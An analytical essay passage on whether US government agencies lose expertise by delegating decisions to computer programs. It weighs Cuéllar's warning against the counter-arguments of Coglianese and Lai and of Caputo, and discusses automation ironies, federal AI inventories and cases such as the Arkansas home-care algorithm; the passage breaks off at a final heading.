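# Loss of Agency Expertise to Computerised Decisions, and the Cost of Rebuilding It

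## Agencies, their experts and their computers

Government agencies apply expert knowledge under legal powers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides, and the Department of Veterans Affairs works out what veterans should receive for their injuries. For a long time people did nearly all of this work, using machines to count and file. Computer programs now do a growing part of it, including some tasks that used to require a trained specialist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who then sat on the California Supreme Court, called this practice "cyberdelegation" in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016), and warned that an agency that loses its expertise this way will pay heavily to recover it. Whether he is right depends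 largely on what kind of knowledge an agency's experts have and how much of it a program can take over.

### Why legislatures create agencies

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an American agency broadly, as "each authority of the Government of the United States" apart from Congress, the courts and some others. The worry about lost expertise concerns a narrower group, the agencies whose decisions rest on specialist knowledge.

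*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) sets out the standard account of why legislatures delegate decisions to agencies. The world is too complicated and changes too fast for Congress to settle every question by statute, so it delegates to agencies that can build up expertise and respond quickly. The railroads were the first major American case. Between 1850 and 1890 the track in operation grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles, and neither courts nor state legislatures could work out a "just and reasonable" rate for a particular line. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts an 1871 collision near Boston that killed 29 passengers; investigators found that the railroad company had broken no existing law. Massachusetts had created a commission of railroad specialists two years earlier. Congress followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission,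 which could compel testimony, examine the companies' books and make them all keep accounts in the same form.

Sheer numbers are another reason. In the 1930s the Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in its first four months, according to Caputo, and no legislature could have dealt with them one by one. Consistency goes along with scale. Two people with the same injury ought to get the same answer whichever office they walk into, and a single body that trains its staff on a single set of rules has a better chance of managing this than a large number of separate courts. (It often fails all the same, which is one reason agencies buy software.)

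The judges and legislators who are supposed to check an agency know less about the subject delegated to it than the agency does. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted this during the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have usually dealt with this by examining the agency's reasons. In a 1913 railroad case, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the commission's conclusions as such, but could examine its record to see whether it had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. An agency must therefore write down what it relied on and why it decided as it did. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, and in June 2026 it ended the protection that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of expert agencies at will. The duty to explain has survived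 both rulings, and it requires someone at the agency who can explain the decision.

### What the experts know

Some of an expert's knowledge is written facts and rules, such as how much pesticide residue is allowed on fruit or which conditions qualify for a benefit. Anyone can look these up. A program can store them in full and will probably apply them more consistently than a tired clerk.

Practised skill is harder to describe. An examiner who has read several thousand medical files may notice that a doctor's letter does not fit the scan before being able to say what is wrong with it. In *Machines as Bureaucrats*, the opening essay of the same series in The Regulatory Review, Cuéllar observed that older programs were bad at things people do almost "without thinking", like classifying what they see or making sense of an idiom. Nobody had managed to write down the rules for doing them. Programs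 that learn from examples do not need the rules, and they can now copy a good deal of practised skill if someone has recorded enough instances of it. But they copy only the performance, so a program may match the examiner's verdicts on ordinary files and still go wrong on an unfamiliar one, where the examiner would have slowed down and asked a colleague.

Much of what an agency knows belongs to no one person. Between them, the members of a review team know which laboratory's figures needed correcting last time and why the office dropped a certain test ten years ago. The agency keeps this knowledge in its records and routines, and older staff pass it on when they train newer ones, so it can outlast any employee. What an agency can do through these means, as distinct from what any individual knows, is usually called organisational expertise. A program with access to the files can copy the written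 part, and current language models read files very fast, but somebody has to record the unwritten part first. In *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cuéllar described a gap between a machine and a person who knows an agency's culture and routines, and thought that systems able to learn and adapt might narrow it. They may well, but even a program that decides cases well does not by itself give junior examiners the expertise of senior ones.

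### How a program reaches a result

The word "program" covers any computer system that makes or shapes an agency's decisions. These systems work in quite different ways, which an invented claim can illustrate. A 52-year-old warehouse worker with an injured spine applies for a disability allowance. She can lift no more than 5 kilograms, can sit for no more than 40 minutes at a time, and has paid contributions for 19 years. The allowance goes to people who can do neither heavy work nor desk work and who have contributed for at least ten years.

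An expert system, in the strict sense, applies if-then rules that its builders wrote by asking experienced examiners how they decide. If a claimant can lift less than 10 kilograms, rule out heavy work. If she cannot sit for an hour, rule out desk work. If neither kind of work remains and she has ten years of contributions, grant the allowance. When a claimant meets the first two conditions, the program adds both conclusions to the facts of her claim, then uses them with her contribution record to grant the allowance. It can print every step, and the agency can send her the printout as its reasons. The weakness is that the program cannot take account of a problem nobody thought to include in the rules, such as blackouts.

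A program that learns from data needs past decisions, so the agency supplies, say, 100,000 old claims with the examiner's decision on each. The program turns each claim into numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the claim would be granted. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the predictions are poor. In training, the program repeatedly compares its predictions with the examiners' decisions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Suppose that in the finished program the woman's lifting limit adds 1.2 to the sum, her sitting limit 0.9 and her age 0.4, against a fixed starting value of −1.0. The sum, *z*, is then 1.5, which the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−*z*), converts to 0.82. If the agency has set the threshold at 0.7, she gets her allowance. The 0.82 means, roughly, that examiners granted about four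 in five claims like hers. The figure has no legal reasoning behind it, and it reflects any mistakes the examiners made. A person can still see what drove the result when there are only three weights, but a neural network, the design behind most current AI, combines millions or billions of them, so no one can read the reason directly from the weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent reasons for an answer, but those reasons do not necessarily match the computation that produced it.

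Cuéllar drew this distinction himself in his first essay for The Regulatory Review, which contrasts "traditional expert systems" with machine learning, but he did not always keep to it. When writing about drug approval, he referred to "expert systems" that would analyse genetic information. His last essay for The Regulatory Review discusses "automated expert systems" alongside algorithms too opaque for officials to understand entirely, and such opacity hardly fits a program that can print its own rules. His phrase makes most sense as a name for any program that does an expert's analysis, however it was built.

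### Complements and substitutes

A program is a complement to experts when it makes their work more valuable, and a substitute when it makes their work less needed. For example, an office of ten reviewers might decide 200 applications a year, some of them badly because time is short. With a program that finds the relevant studies and lays them side by side, the ten might decide 300 a year and make fewer mistakes. An eleventh reviewer would then add 30 decisions a year instead of 20, so the program would have made reviewers more valuable. If the office instead had a program that decided all but the hardest applications, two reviewers could get through the 200, and the office would no longer need the other eight for this work.

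Few real tools are purely substitutes or purely complements, because a reviewer's job is made up of many tasks. A program might, for example, check the calculations in every application and flag odd results. It is a substitute for reviewers in checking calculations, and a reviewer hired next year may never learn to do that by hand. But the program is a complement when it comes to interpreting the results, since somebody still has to decide what the odd ones mean and has more of them to consider than before. Asking whether a program replaces experts is therefore not very useful without specifying the task. The answer may also change over time, and Cuéllar warned that programs that are complements today may become substitutes later.

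### From punch cards to chatbots

The cases Cuéllar collected in The Regulatory Review's *The Surprising Use of Automation by Regulatory Agencies* already include software that complements experts and software that replaces them. The EPA was under pressure to test more than 80,000 chemicals, too many for slow and costly animal experiments, so it turned to computer models of toxicity, including a "virtual liver" then in development. These models seem to have complemented toxicologists' work by letting them consider chemicals they would otherwise never have reached. In 2013 the Department of Veterans Affairs launched software that reportedly calculated a veteran's degree of disability, from zero to 100%, from a questionnaire the veteran filled in, a task previously done by human "raters". Cuéllar's remaining example was a drug application to the FDA for which an algorithm had selected the statistical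 models. State governments were also automating, some of them badly. Calo and Citron describe a Colorado benefits system with more than 900 coded rules that had never gone through public comment. It cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by applying limits that no law authorised. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set hours of care for disabled people. It reduced an amputee's care on the ground that he had "no foot problems", and officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how the system worked.

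By 2020 nearly half of federal agencies were using AI or looking into it, according to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report to a federal advisory body, as cited by Calo and Citron. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the government's auditors at GAO, found that 11 agencies' reported uses of programs that generate text and images rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, publishes the official count of all AI uses. Its 2025 inventory, updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", which broadly means that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise over the previous year at 69%, which fits the 2024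 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026) gives a rise of 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total of 1,757.

The count is a rough guide. According to Global Government Forum, only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full deployment. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total also understates everyday use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial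 products in consolidated form. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

Who builds the programs and what the staff around them still do both matter for agency expertise. Brookings found that outside contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave such details. Official registers tend to contain little information about staff. Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, covered 409 systems at 42 institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. They also found that the entries described technical capabilities at length but mostly omitted the judgment and training that employees need to run the systems.

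## The view that reliance on computers drains expertise and is hard to undo

Cuéllar's warning is only a few sentences long and appears in a December 2016 essay in The Regulatory Review, where he explained why agencies find it hard to remove algorithms from legal decisions. His example was drug approval. As DNA sequencing and genetic medicine advanced, he could easily imagine expert systems doing more of the analysis behind the approval of specialised drugs. Such programs might complement the agency's expertise for now, but "they may become substitutes at a later time". Once the expertise "begins to erode", the agency "will face steep costs in recovering" it.

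### Cuéllar's argument in four steps

Laid out as an argument, the passage comes to this:

1. Computer programs will take a growing part in agencies' decisions.
2. Programs that complement an agency's expertise today may substitute for it later.
3. Where programs substitute for expertise, the expertise erodes.
4. An agency that wants its expertise back will have to pay heavily for it.

Cuéllar makes a fairly good case that computer programs will play a growing role in agency decisions. Besides his cases from the EPA, the FDA and Veterans Affairs, he writes in The Regulatory Review that agencies will be pushed towards automation by contractors with products to sell, lawyers who attack arbitrary decisions, and civil society groups that want predictable ones. He also imagines "sleek black boxes" there that start out helping judges with disability claims and end up displacing supervisors and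 division heads. The latest federal inventory lists thousands of uses, which supports his view of the general trend.

Cuéllar's evidence on drugs is weaker. In the FDA application he cites, the algorithm chose the statistical models, a task traditionally done by specialists called pharmacometricians. But he took his account of the benefits from a press release in which the developer promised drug companies results in less than half the time. The labour saved seems to have been the applicant's, so the example does not show the FDA giving up work its own reviewers used to do.

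He asserts that complements may turn into substitutes but does not say how this would happen or which tasks would go first. The veterans' disability software did take over work from human raters, but nothing in his account suggests that it had ever complemented them. He offers even less support for the claim that expertise erodes, introducing it in a clause beginning with "once" that takes the erosion for granted. He also asserts that recovering the expertise would be very costly, although his discussion of path dependence makes this somewhat plausible.

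### Why the choice persists

Path dependence occurs when an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so that people keep an arrangement they would not choose if they were starting over. Cuéllar gives two sources of it, one of which is the cost of replacing infrastructure. An agency that installs a program usually also converts its records, rewrites its forms and connects the program to the system that sends out payments or licences. A replacement program must work with all of these, or the agency must redo them.

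The other source is habit, since a program "habituates people to make decisions in a particular way". Cuéllar developed the point in a longer paper, "Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State", which Bailey (2016) discussed in *Robo-Bureaucrats*, an article for the magazine Reason. The raters at Veterans Affairs could override their software, but in 2014 they did so in less than 2% of 1.4 million decisions. The low rate could reflect habit or agreement with the software. It could also reflect pressure, because managers who wanted faster approvals were pressing raters to accept the results, and every override went to a supervisor. The software was awarding more than the raters had, because it could not detect when veterans exaggerated their symptoms. Cuéllar observed that organised interests tend to defend existing arrangements, and the higher awards would presumably give this one some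 defenders.

Software can also shape how staff habitually work. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes the tool that the Social Security Administration's adjudicators use to write up disability claims. If the law allows several methods of reasoning through a claim but the tool makes one of them awkward, adjudicators will tend to avoid that method, and the courts, which see the tool's write-up, will find no trace of it. A new adjudicator who has only worked in the tool might not learn that the method exists.

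Losing expertise can lock an agency into using a program. Suppose an office employs 40 examiners at $150,000 each, or $6 million a year, and replaces them with a program that costs $12 million to install and $2 million a year to run. It saves $4 million a year and recovers the installation cost in three years. Ten years later the vendor raises the annual charge to $7 million. If the office still had its examiners, it would go back to them and save $1 million a year. Without them, it would have to recruit 40 people and pay them through two years of training while still paying for the program. That would cost an extra $12 million, which would take twelve years to recover, so the office pays the higher charge.

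Agencies also have a legal reason to keep using a program, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. An agency that admits a program was unfit casts doubt on every enforcement decision it made with the program's help, and appeals against those decisions can run for years. Officials therefore have a motive not to look too closely at the program, and the number of decisions at stake grows the longer they wait.

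Agencies differ in how readily they give up a program. When a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using its home-care algorithm, the department issued an "emergency" rule to get round the order, and the judge found it in contempt. New York was still using the same algorithm when Calo and Citron wrote. But Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its program decide fraud cases after people sued. Karanicolas notes that the US Patent and Trademark Office never deployed a tool called Sigma, because it made only users with a computer science background more efficient. Path dependence evidently varies in degree, and a program is probably easiest to abandon before anyone has reorganised the work around it.

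### Other ways for expertise to drain away

Cuéllar mentions only reliance on programs as a cause of erosion, but an agency can lose expertise to automation without any of its experts forgetting anything. Offices usually start newcomers on routine files, which are the easiest for programs to take over. If an office then stops hiring juniors but keeps its senior staff, the loss of expertise won't show until the seniors retire.

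Budget cuts can also drain an agency's expertise. Michigan's unemployment agency had 1,200 staff overseeing claims before 2013, and officials expected a new program, which cost nearly $45 million, to eliminate 400 of those jobs. In two years the program accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The agency later reviewed its fraud cases and reversed 64% of them, according to Calo and Citron. Such a review requires people who can judge a claim. If a legislature cuts an agency's budget by the savings it expects from a program, the agency loses examiners whether or not the program works, and fewer people remain who can check the program's decisions.

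Knowledge can also move to the vendor or elsewhere outside the agency. The algorithm that replaced Arkansas's nurses came from a nonprofit coalition, and a software company put it into operation. At trial, the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, checked one woman's case by hand and found a mistake that the agency had missed. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who brought the case, found many more problems by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of over 150 people who had come to him for help. Building a program in-house may not keep the knowledge in the agency either. Idaho's health agency commissioned its own budget tool, but when lawyers asked the employees how they had made it, "everybody pointed a finger at somebody else".

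An agency that has lost this expertise will have trouble buying a better program. To commission a replacement, someone has to write down what the new program should do and then test whether a bidder's product does it. Staff who have only ever seen the old program's results can at best ask for a program that does the same thing, and they may have to ask the old vendor what that is.

However, the lawsuits show that officials did not understand a program, which is not quite evidence that they had forgotten how to do the work. The Arkansas case reached a federal court in the same year that the nurses stopped setting hours, too soon for them to have forgotten how to assess a patient. The state had no expertise in the algorithm, and never had. An agency needs to understand both the subject and the program to catch the program's mistakes, but only its knowledge of the subject can erode in the way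 Cuéllar feared.

### The operator kept for emergencies

The classic account of how experts lose that knowledge comes from industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described several ways automating a process can worsen the problem of human error. She called them ironies, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in her sense as "a solution which increases rather than reduces a problem".

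Her argument begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. They must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. These jobs require skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves.

Experienced operators controlling a plant by hand can move it to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

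Diagnosing a fault raises a similar difficulty, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They acquire this kind of knowledge by acting on a process and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practice is no substitute for that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

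Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looks. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A more basic difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. If the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should trust the operator, who "has been given an impossible task". Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or training them on simulators, although simulators cannot prepare them for a fault that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

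Her paper is short and mostly reasons from other people's studies, but it has been very influential. In a 2017 article also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch found 1,800 scholarly works that cited her paper and argued that later accidents illustrated problems she had raised. An earlier experiment that Strauch describes supports her view of monitoring better than the citations do. In it, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people noticed system failures better when they were controlling a system by hand than when they were monitoring an automated one.

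What Bainbridge wrote about knowledge and later generations applies more directly to government agencies than what she wrote about the decay of fast physical skills. A drug reviewer has months to reach a decision and can look things up or ask a colleague, so losing those skills hardly matters. She also observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If a program decides the ordinary disability claims, the examiner sees only the unusual ones, and has to recognise what is unusual about them without a steady run of ordinary claims for comparison.

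### Expertise as the ground of an agency's authority

Cuéllar treats lost expertise mainly as a harm to the agency. Calo and Citron think it also weakens the case for giving the agency its powers. They observe that Cuéllar, in the longer paper, discusses the trade-offs of delegating decisions to machines but does not question the justification for having agencies at all. Calo and Citron take up that question.

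The American Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. Courts have let Congress hand much of that power to agencies, largely because agencies can supply the expertise and flexibility that a legislature lacks. An agency no longer supplies these if it passes its decisions to a program that its officials can neither explain nor adjust. Calo and Citron write that a "Congress of machines has no need for a middle person," since Congress could just as well hire the software company itself.

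Calo and Citron distinguish reliance on computers from ordinary outsourcing. Human contractors may be hard to hold to account, but they can still know the subject, exercise discretion and give reasons. Calo and Citron also reject a legal defence of machine learning. When Congress delegates power to an agency, courts require it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Two other legal scholars, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argued that machine learning meets this requirement because its designers must always specify a goal for the program to maximise. Calo and Citron doubt that such a goal resembles a principle meant to guide officials. Even if the requirement were met, they reply, that would not preserve the reason for delegating, which was the agency's expertise and discretion.

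If agencies hold power because of their expertise, then an agency that has thrown its expertise away seems to have lost an important reason for holding power. The argument still has to show that automation throws expertise away. An agency that understands, tests and can change its software has expertise that Congress lacks. Calo and Citron accept that this is possible in principle, though two decades of evidence have made them sceptical. Most of their evidence comes from lawsuits against state agencies. Calo and Citron acknowledge that litigated cases are presumably the worst, but add that there may be many more like them. They do not want to abolish agencies or ban software. They blame much of the trouble on legislatures that underfund agencies, and would have agencies adopt software only where it strengthens the reasons for giving them power.

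### Automating while the experts leave

Karanicolas applies the same concern to enforcement, but first acknowledges that automation helps agencies with more work than their staff can handle. When Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, traders on the New York Stock Exchange exchanged between 300,000 and 400,000 shares a day. They now exchange billions. An EPA pilot that used a program to choose which sites to inspect improved detection of hazardous-waste violations by 47%. Karanicolas still warns of "a hollowing out of the expertise" on which agencies' legitimacy rests, because programs make judgments that staff used to make and the staff may be unable to explain the results.

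Keeping a person in the process does not reassure him much. People tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, and a review thorough enough to prevent this might take as many hours as deciding the case from scratch. He wants agencies to keep asking whether they should retire a program, and to consider how replacing staff will affect the agencies' expertise. Like Cuéllar, he gives reasons to expect expertise to erode but does not measure the loss.

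A year later, Karanicolas returned to the subject in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (2025). The Trump administration was carrying out mass layoffs, and Elon Musk was claiming that AI could painlessly take over a huge proportion of federal jobs. Agencies' early experiments with AI had suffered from a lack of technical expertise. Karanicolas wrote that agencies now faced the opposite problem, because they were shedding "a generation's worth of human subject-matter expertise" in favour of automated systems. He expected this loss to make it harder for them to tell whether the new programs were working, at a time when officials already tend to overrate AI and dislike writing off money they have spent.

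This combination is alarming, but it differs somewhat from the process Cuéllar described, in which a program works well, people come to rely on it, and their expertise fades. In 2025 the layoffs came before the programs had proved themselves. An agency may end up equally dependent either way, and perhaps more suddenly after layoffs, but an administration's dismissal of experts is not evidence that using a program makes expertise fade.

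### What has to be true

Whether Cuéllar's conclusion holds depends partly on when a program stops assisting experts and starts replacing them. If programs mostly continue to assist experts, an agency has good reason to keep its experts.

Bainbridge gives a plausible mechanism by which skills could fade when a program does the work, but agency work is slower than running a plant, and experts may keep up their knowledge by other means. The effect may also differ between people who once had a skill and newcomers who never acquired it.

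The harm from losing expertise depends heavily on whether an agency can supervise a program whose work it can no longer do, though Cuéllar does not list this question among his steps. If testing and outside checks are enough to catch a program's mistakes, an agency could lose the underlying skill without much harm. His proposals in The Regulatory Review, such as making particular officials accountable for automated decisions, make sense only if those officials can tell when a program is wrong.

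A final question is how the cost of rebuilding lost expertise compares with the cost of keeping it. If an agency could hire trained people from companies or universities within a few months, the loss would be a minor problem. If it had to train a new generation while relying on a program it could not check, Cuéllar's "steep costs" would include the mistakes the agency made in the meantime.

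## The view that agencies lose little they need, or lose it for other reasons

Agencies shed skills whenever their tools change. The Social Security Administration once needed people who could run punch-card machines, and nobody suggests that it should train new ones. A critic of Cuéllar can therefore accept that programs erode expertise and question whether the agency still needs it. Another critic might doubt that programs are the main cause, since budgets, pay, politics and contracts shaped what agencies knew long before AI. If the lost skills no longer matter, the first critic would advise the agency to train people to test programs. The second would advise it to fight to keep its staff, whatever it does about software.

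### Judging a program against the people it replaces

The argument that agencies can do without old skills starts from how unreliably people decide. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) lists familiar weaknesses, including fatigue, poor memory, racial bias and a habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. Groups often do worse, because they tend to exaggerate biases their members share. In 1986 tired managers under pressure from colleagues approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, and all seven crew members died. Even in routine work, decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one Social Security official to another, so some of what passes for expertise there must be habit or temperament.

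Coglianese and Lai contrast this record with research on what algorithms could do. If judges used them for bail decisions, they might jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime. Environmental regulators might identify up to 600% more water polluters. Both figures are estimates of what would happen if officials adopted the algorithms. A program may also be easier to fix than a workforce. Correcting one biased examiner on appeal does little about the thousands of others, as Caputo points out, whereas correcting a shared program affects every case it handles.

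*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) describes the choice as one between human algorithms and digital ones. A program therefore has to perform better than the existing process, and it can do that while making many mistakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that examiners decide 12% of disability claims wrongly and a program decides 7% wrongly. The agency adopts the program, and in time nobody there can decide a claim by hand. Occasionally a change such as a new disease causes the program to get 30% of claims wrong until someone repairs it. If these bad spells take up a tenth of the time, the average error rate is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 30%, or 9.3%, which is still below the examiners' 12%. The bad spells would have to fill about 22% of the time before the agency did worse than it had with examiners. So automating could still have been the right decision even if the agency lost the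 skill completely and regretted the loss every few years.

Cuéllar's defenders would dispute the inputs. How long a bad spell lasts depends on how soon someone notices it, and an agency without examiners may be slow to notice. An average also treats all errors alike, though Coglianese and Lai accept that some matter more than others. In their example, the Postal Service might tolerate a few more missorted letters to save a great deal of money, but nobody should accept greater safety risks on offshore oil rigs for that reason.

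### When they would let an agency automate

Coglianese and Lai set four preconditions, and advise against automating a task that falls well short on any of them. The agency needs the money, computers and skilled people to build, test, maintain and oversee the program, though some of the people may be contractors. It needs a goal that it can state mathematically, so fairness can be a goal only after someone defines it and decides how much accuracy to give up for it. It needs data on many similar past cases, which rules out one-of-a-kind decisions. The data must also be representative of the people or events the program will be used on. They note that an economic forecasting program trained on calm years may fail in a pandemic, and that an economist may fail then too.

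If a task passes, officials should compare how well and how cheaply the program and the existing process do it, how each treats the people directly affected, and how the errors of each affect everyone else. For high-stakes decisions, they should also test the program carefully and, in many cases, consult the public. An agency might run the program alongside human decision-makers for a while, publish the results and invite outside auditors.

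None of the three comparisons considers lost expertise separately. If it appears at all, it appears as a saving, because needing fewer staff counts in a program's favour. But Coglianese and Lai also tell agencies to keep validating a new program early in its use, "before any irreversible loss of human capital". That is very close to Cuéllar's worry. They seem to regard the loss as a matter of timing, since the agency can still turn back for a period, but they do not explain how it would know when that period was about to end.

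Their best answer is probably that an automated agency needs different experts, who can define the goal, choose the data, test the results and question the vendor. An agency that replaced a hundred examiners with ten good testers might understand its own decisions better than before, because many agencies have only a rough idea of how often their examiners are wrong.

### Skills that only look obsolete

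The skills an agency can spare are easier to identify in hindsight than in advance. In 2010, a manager could have given sensible reasons for not training anyone in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. When unemployment systems crashed during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials scrambled to find people who could still write it. Caputo cites the episode as evidence of government's general incapacity, but it is also a reason to doubt confident predictions about which skills are obsolete.

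Still, a careful manager could have seen that COBOL differed from punch cards, because agencies had stopped using the card machines but depended on the old COBOL systems every day. This suggests a rough rule that an agency can safely forget a skill once nothing it relies on requires that skill. By this rule, an agency can forget how to add up figures by hand, but not what a spinal injury does to a warehouse worker, because it must still decide such claims and defend its decisions in court, whoever or whatever does the first assessment.

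### Whether auditors need the old skill

Replacing examiners with testers works only if the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For some tasks, they can do this without examiners. If a program chooses which factories to inspect, for example, a count of the violations inspectors find shows whether it chooses well. A disability claim has no such outcome, because the right answer is roughly what a competent examiner would decide under the law. An agency without examiners can therefore only compare its program with old decisions, which become less useful as medicine and work change.

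Engstrom and colleagues propose that an agency set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, then compare their decisions with the program's. A widening gap would suggest that the program had begun to go wrong, or that officials handling other cases had begun deferring to it.

The sample can be small. If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, sets aside 1,000 of them, and finds that the program and the examiners agree on 90% of those, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points. Two examiners who each decide 500 claims a year could do the work. But expertise held by only two people is easily lost. They have few colleagues to consult and no obvious person to train their successors, and when they disagree with the program, someone still has to work out who is right. To preserve the skill, an agency would have to set aside many more claims than are needed for the estimate.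 Benchmarking of this kind therefore partly supports Cuéllar, since it depends on people who still do the old job.

Coglianese and Lai should change their minds about a task if, after the examiners had left, the program made more or worse mistakes than the examiners had made, bad periods included. Cuéllar and those who agree with him should change theirs if agencies that lost their examiners years ago caught and corrected errors as quickly as agencies that kept them. The existing evidence on supervision is only partly relevant, because most of it concerns people who still have the skill.

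### Caputo's case that AI could open agencies up

Calo and Citron feared that agencies would hand decisions to programs that nobody could explain. Caputo thinks AI could have the opposite effect, because agencies are already very hard to understand. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which new technology creates problems that only a more expert government can handle, but outsiders find it harder to follow what the government is doing as it becomes more expert. They demand records, hearings and written reasons instead, and these accumulate until the procedure itself is slow and baffling. The government is then neither very capable nor very accountable.

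His example is a recent change to the national limit on fine particles in the air. The EPA took three years to change one number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation, known in law as a "concise general statement", was 200 pages long.

Caputo's solution is to reduce the work needed to understand agency decisions. Punch cards and databases let agencies handle more cases, but scarce human experts still had to make sense of the results. Current AI can read the record itself. A judge's clerk or a congressional aide could ask it which assumptions an estimate depends on and how the conclusion would change under different ones. A rejected claimant, who now receives a form letter, could receive an explanation of what evidence was missing. Caputo wants more "scrutability", his term for how easily outsiders can understand why the government acted and who was responsible.

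How much AI should do depends on the kind of decision. Caputo expects the most from it in routine claims, where officials match facts to fairly definite rules. In technical decisions, such as drug approvals, he would use it to prepare and explain complicated records while experts make the judgments. When a decision depends on values, such as how much safety to trade for earlier access to a drug, AI should set out the choice and people should make it.

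He would change the law to match. An agency would keep a dossier on each important program, recording its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and every later change. If an update altered decisions substantially, the agency would have to give notice and explain it, because it would in effect have changed its rule. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the program properly and an independent body had confirmed the audit. Agencies would then receive deference for checking their tools, instead of asking for it because they are expert, as they do now.

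This is a serious reply to Calo and Citron, especially because human experts' reasoning is also hard to inspect. An examiner who writes down reasons for refusing a claim may be rationalising a hunch. Caputo admits that language models also invent reasons, and proposes that agencies check each explanation against the evidence it cites and the program's behaviour in similar cases.

Caputo's scheme is a weaker reply to Cuéllar, because a judge with a good chatbot may understand an agency's decision better than any judge does today while the agency employs fewer people who could have reached it unaided. The scheme also needs many experts. Caputo wants audit units inside agencies, outside audits by the GAO and inspectors general, and central review of the programs with the greatest effects, and he acknowledges that the outside auditors and any central reviewer would need technical capacity. He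 does not welcome the loss of agency staff, and he criticises the courts and the president for dismantling expert government just when climate change, pandemics and AI require more of it.

He says the scheme works only if the cost of oversight rises more slowly than the complexity of the programs. If the cost rises in proportion, he writes, the dossier becomes one more layer of procedure and his proposal fails.

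### Delegating to something more expert than oneself

An earlier paper, Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), offers a more general defence of relying on expertise one lacks. Caputo asked when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. His cases were narrow, such as how a company should divide its safety testers' time. But he took his principles from the way Congress and the courts control agencies that know more than they do, and those principles carry over fairly naturally to an agency and its program.

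Those who delegate should do so for a limited purpose and state a clear principle to follow. They should keep some decisions for people, perhaps including the military use of autonomous AI. Where they cannot judge the substance, they can require reasons and a fixed procedure, and they should let affected people take part. Caputo adds that relying on someone else's greater competence is not always a mistake. To do the agencies' work, for example, Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely and would stop being a representative legislature.

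If Congress can supervise the EPA without being able to model air pollution, perhaps the EPA can supervise a computer program without being able to do the program's work. But Congress relies on organised groups to raise the alarm when an agency goes wrong, as Caputo's later article describes. Those groups hire scientists and lawyers who can find flaws in the agency's reasoning. An agency's own expertise matters most where the people disputing its decisions have little. A drug company that disagrees with the FDA has its own experts, but a disabled person whose hours of care have been cut usually has none. In Arkansas, the program's faults came to light largely because a legal aid lawyer went looking for them.

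### Knowledge that agencies never had, or lost before the programs came

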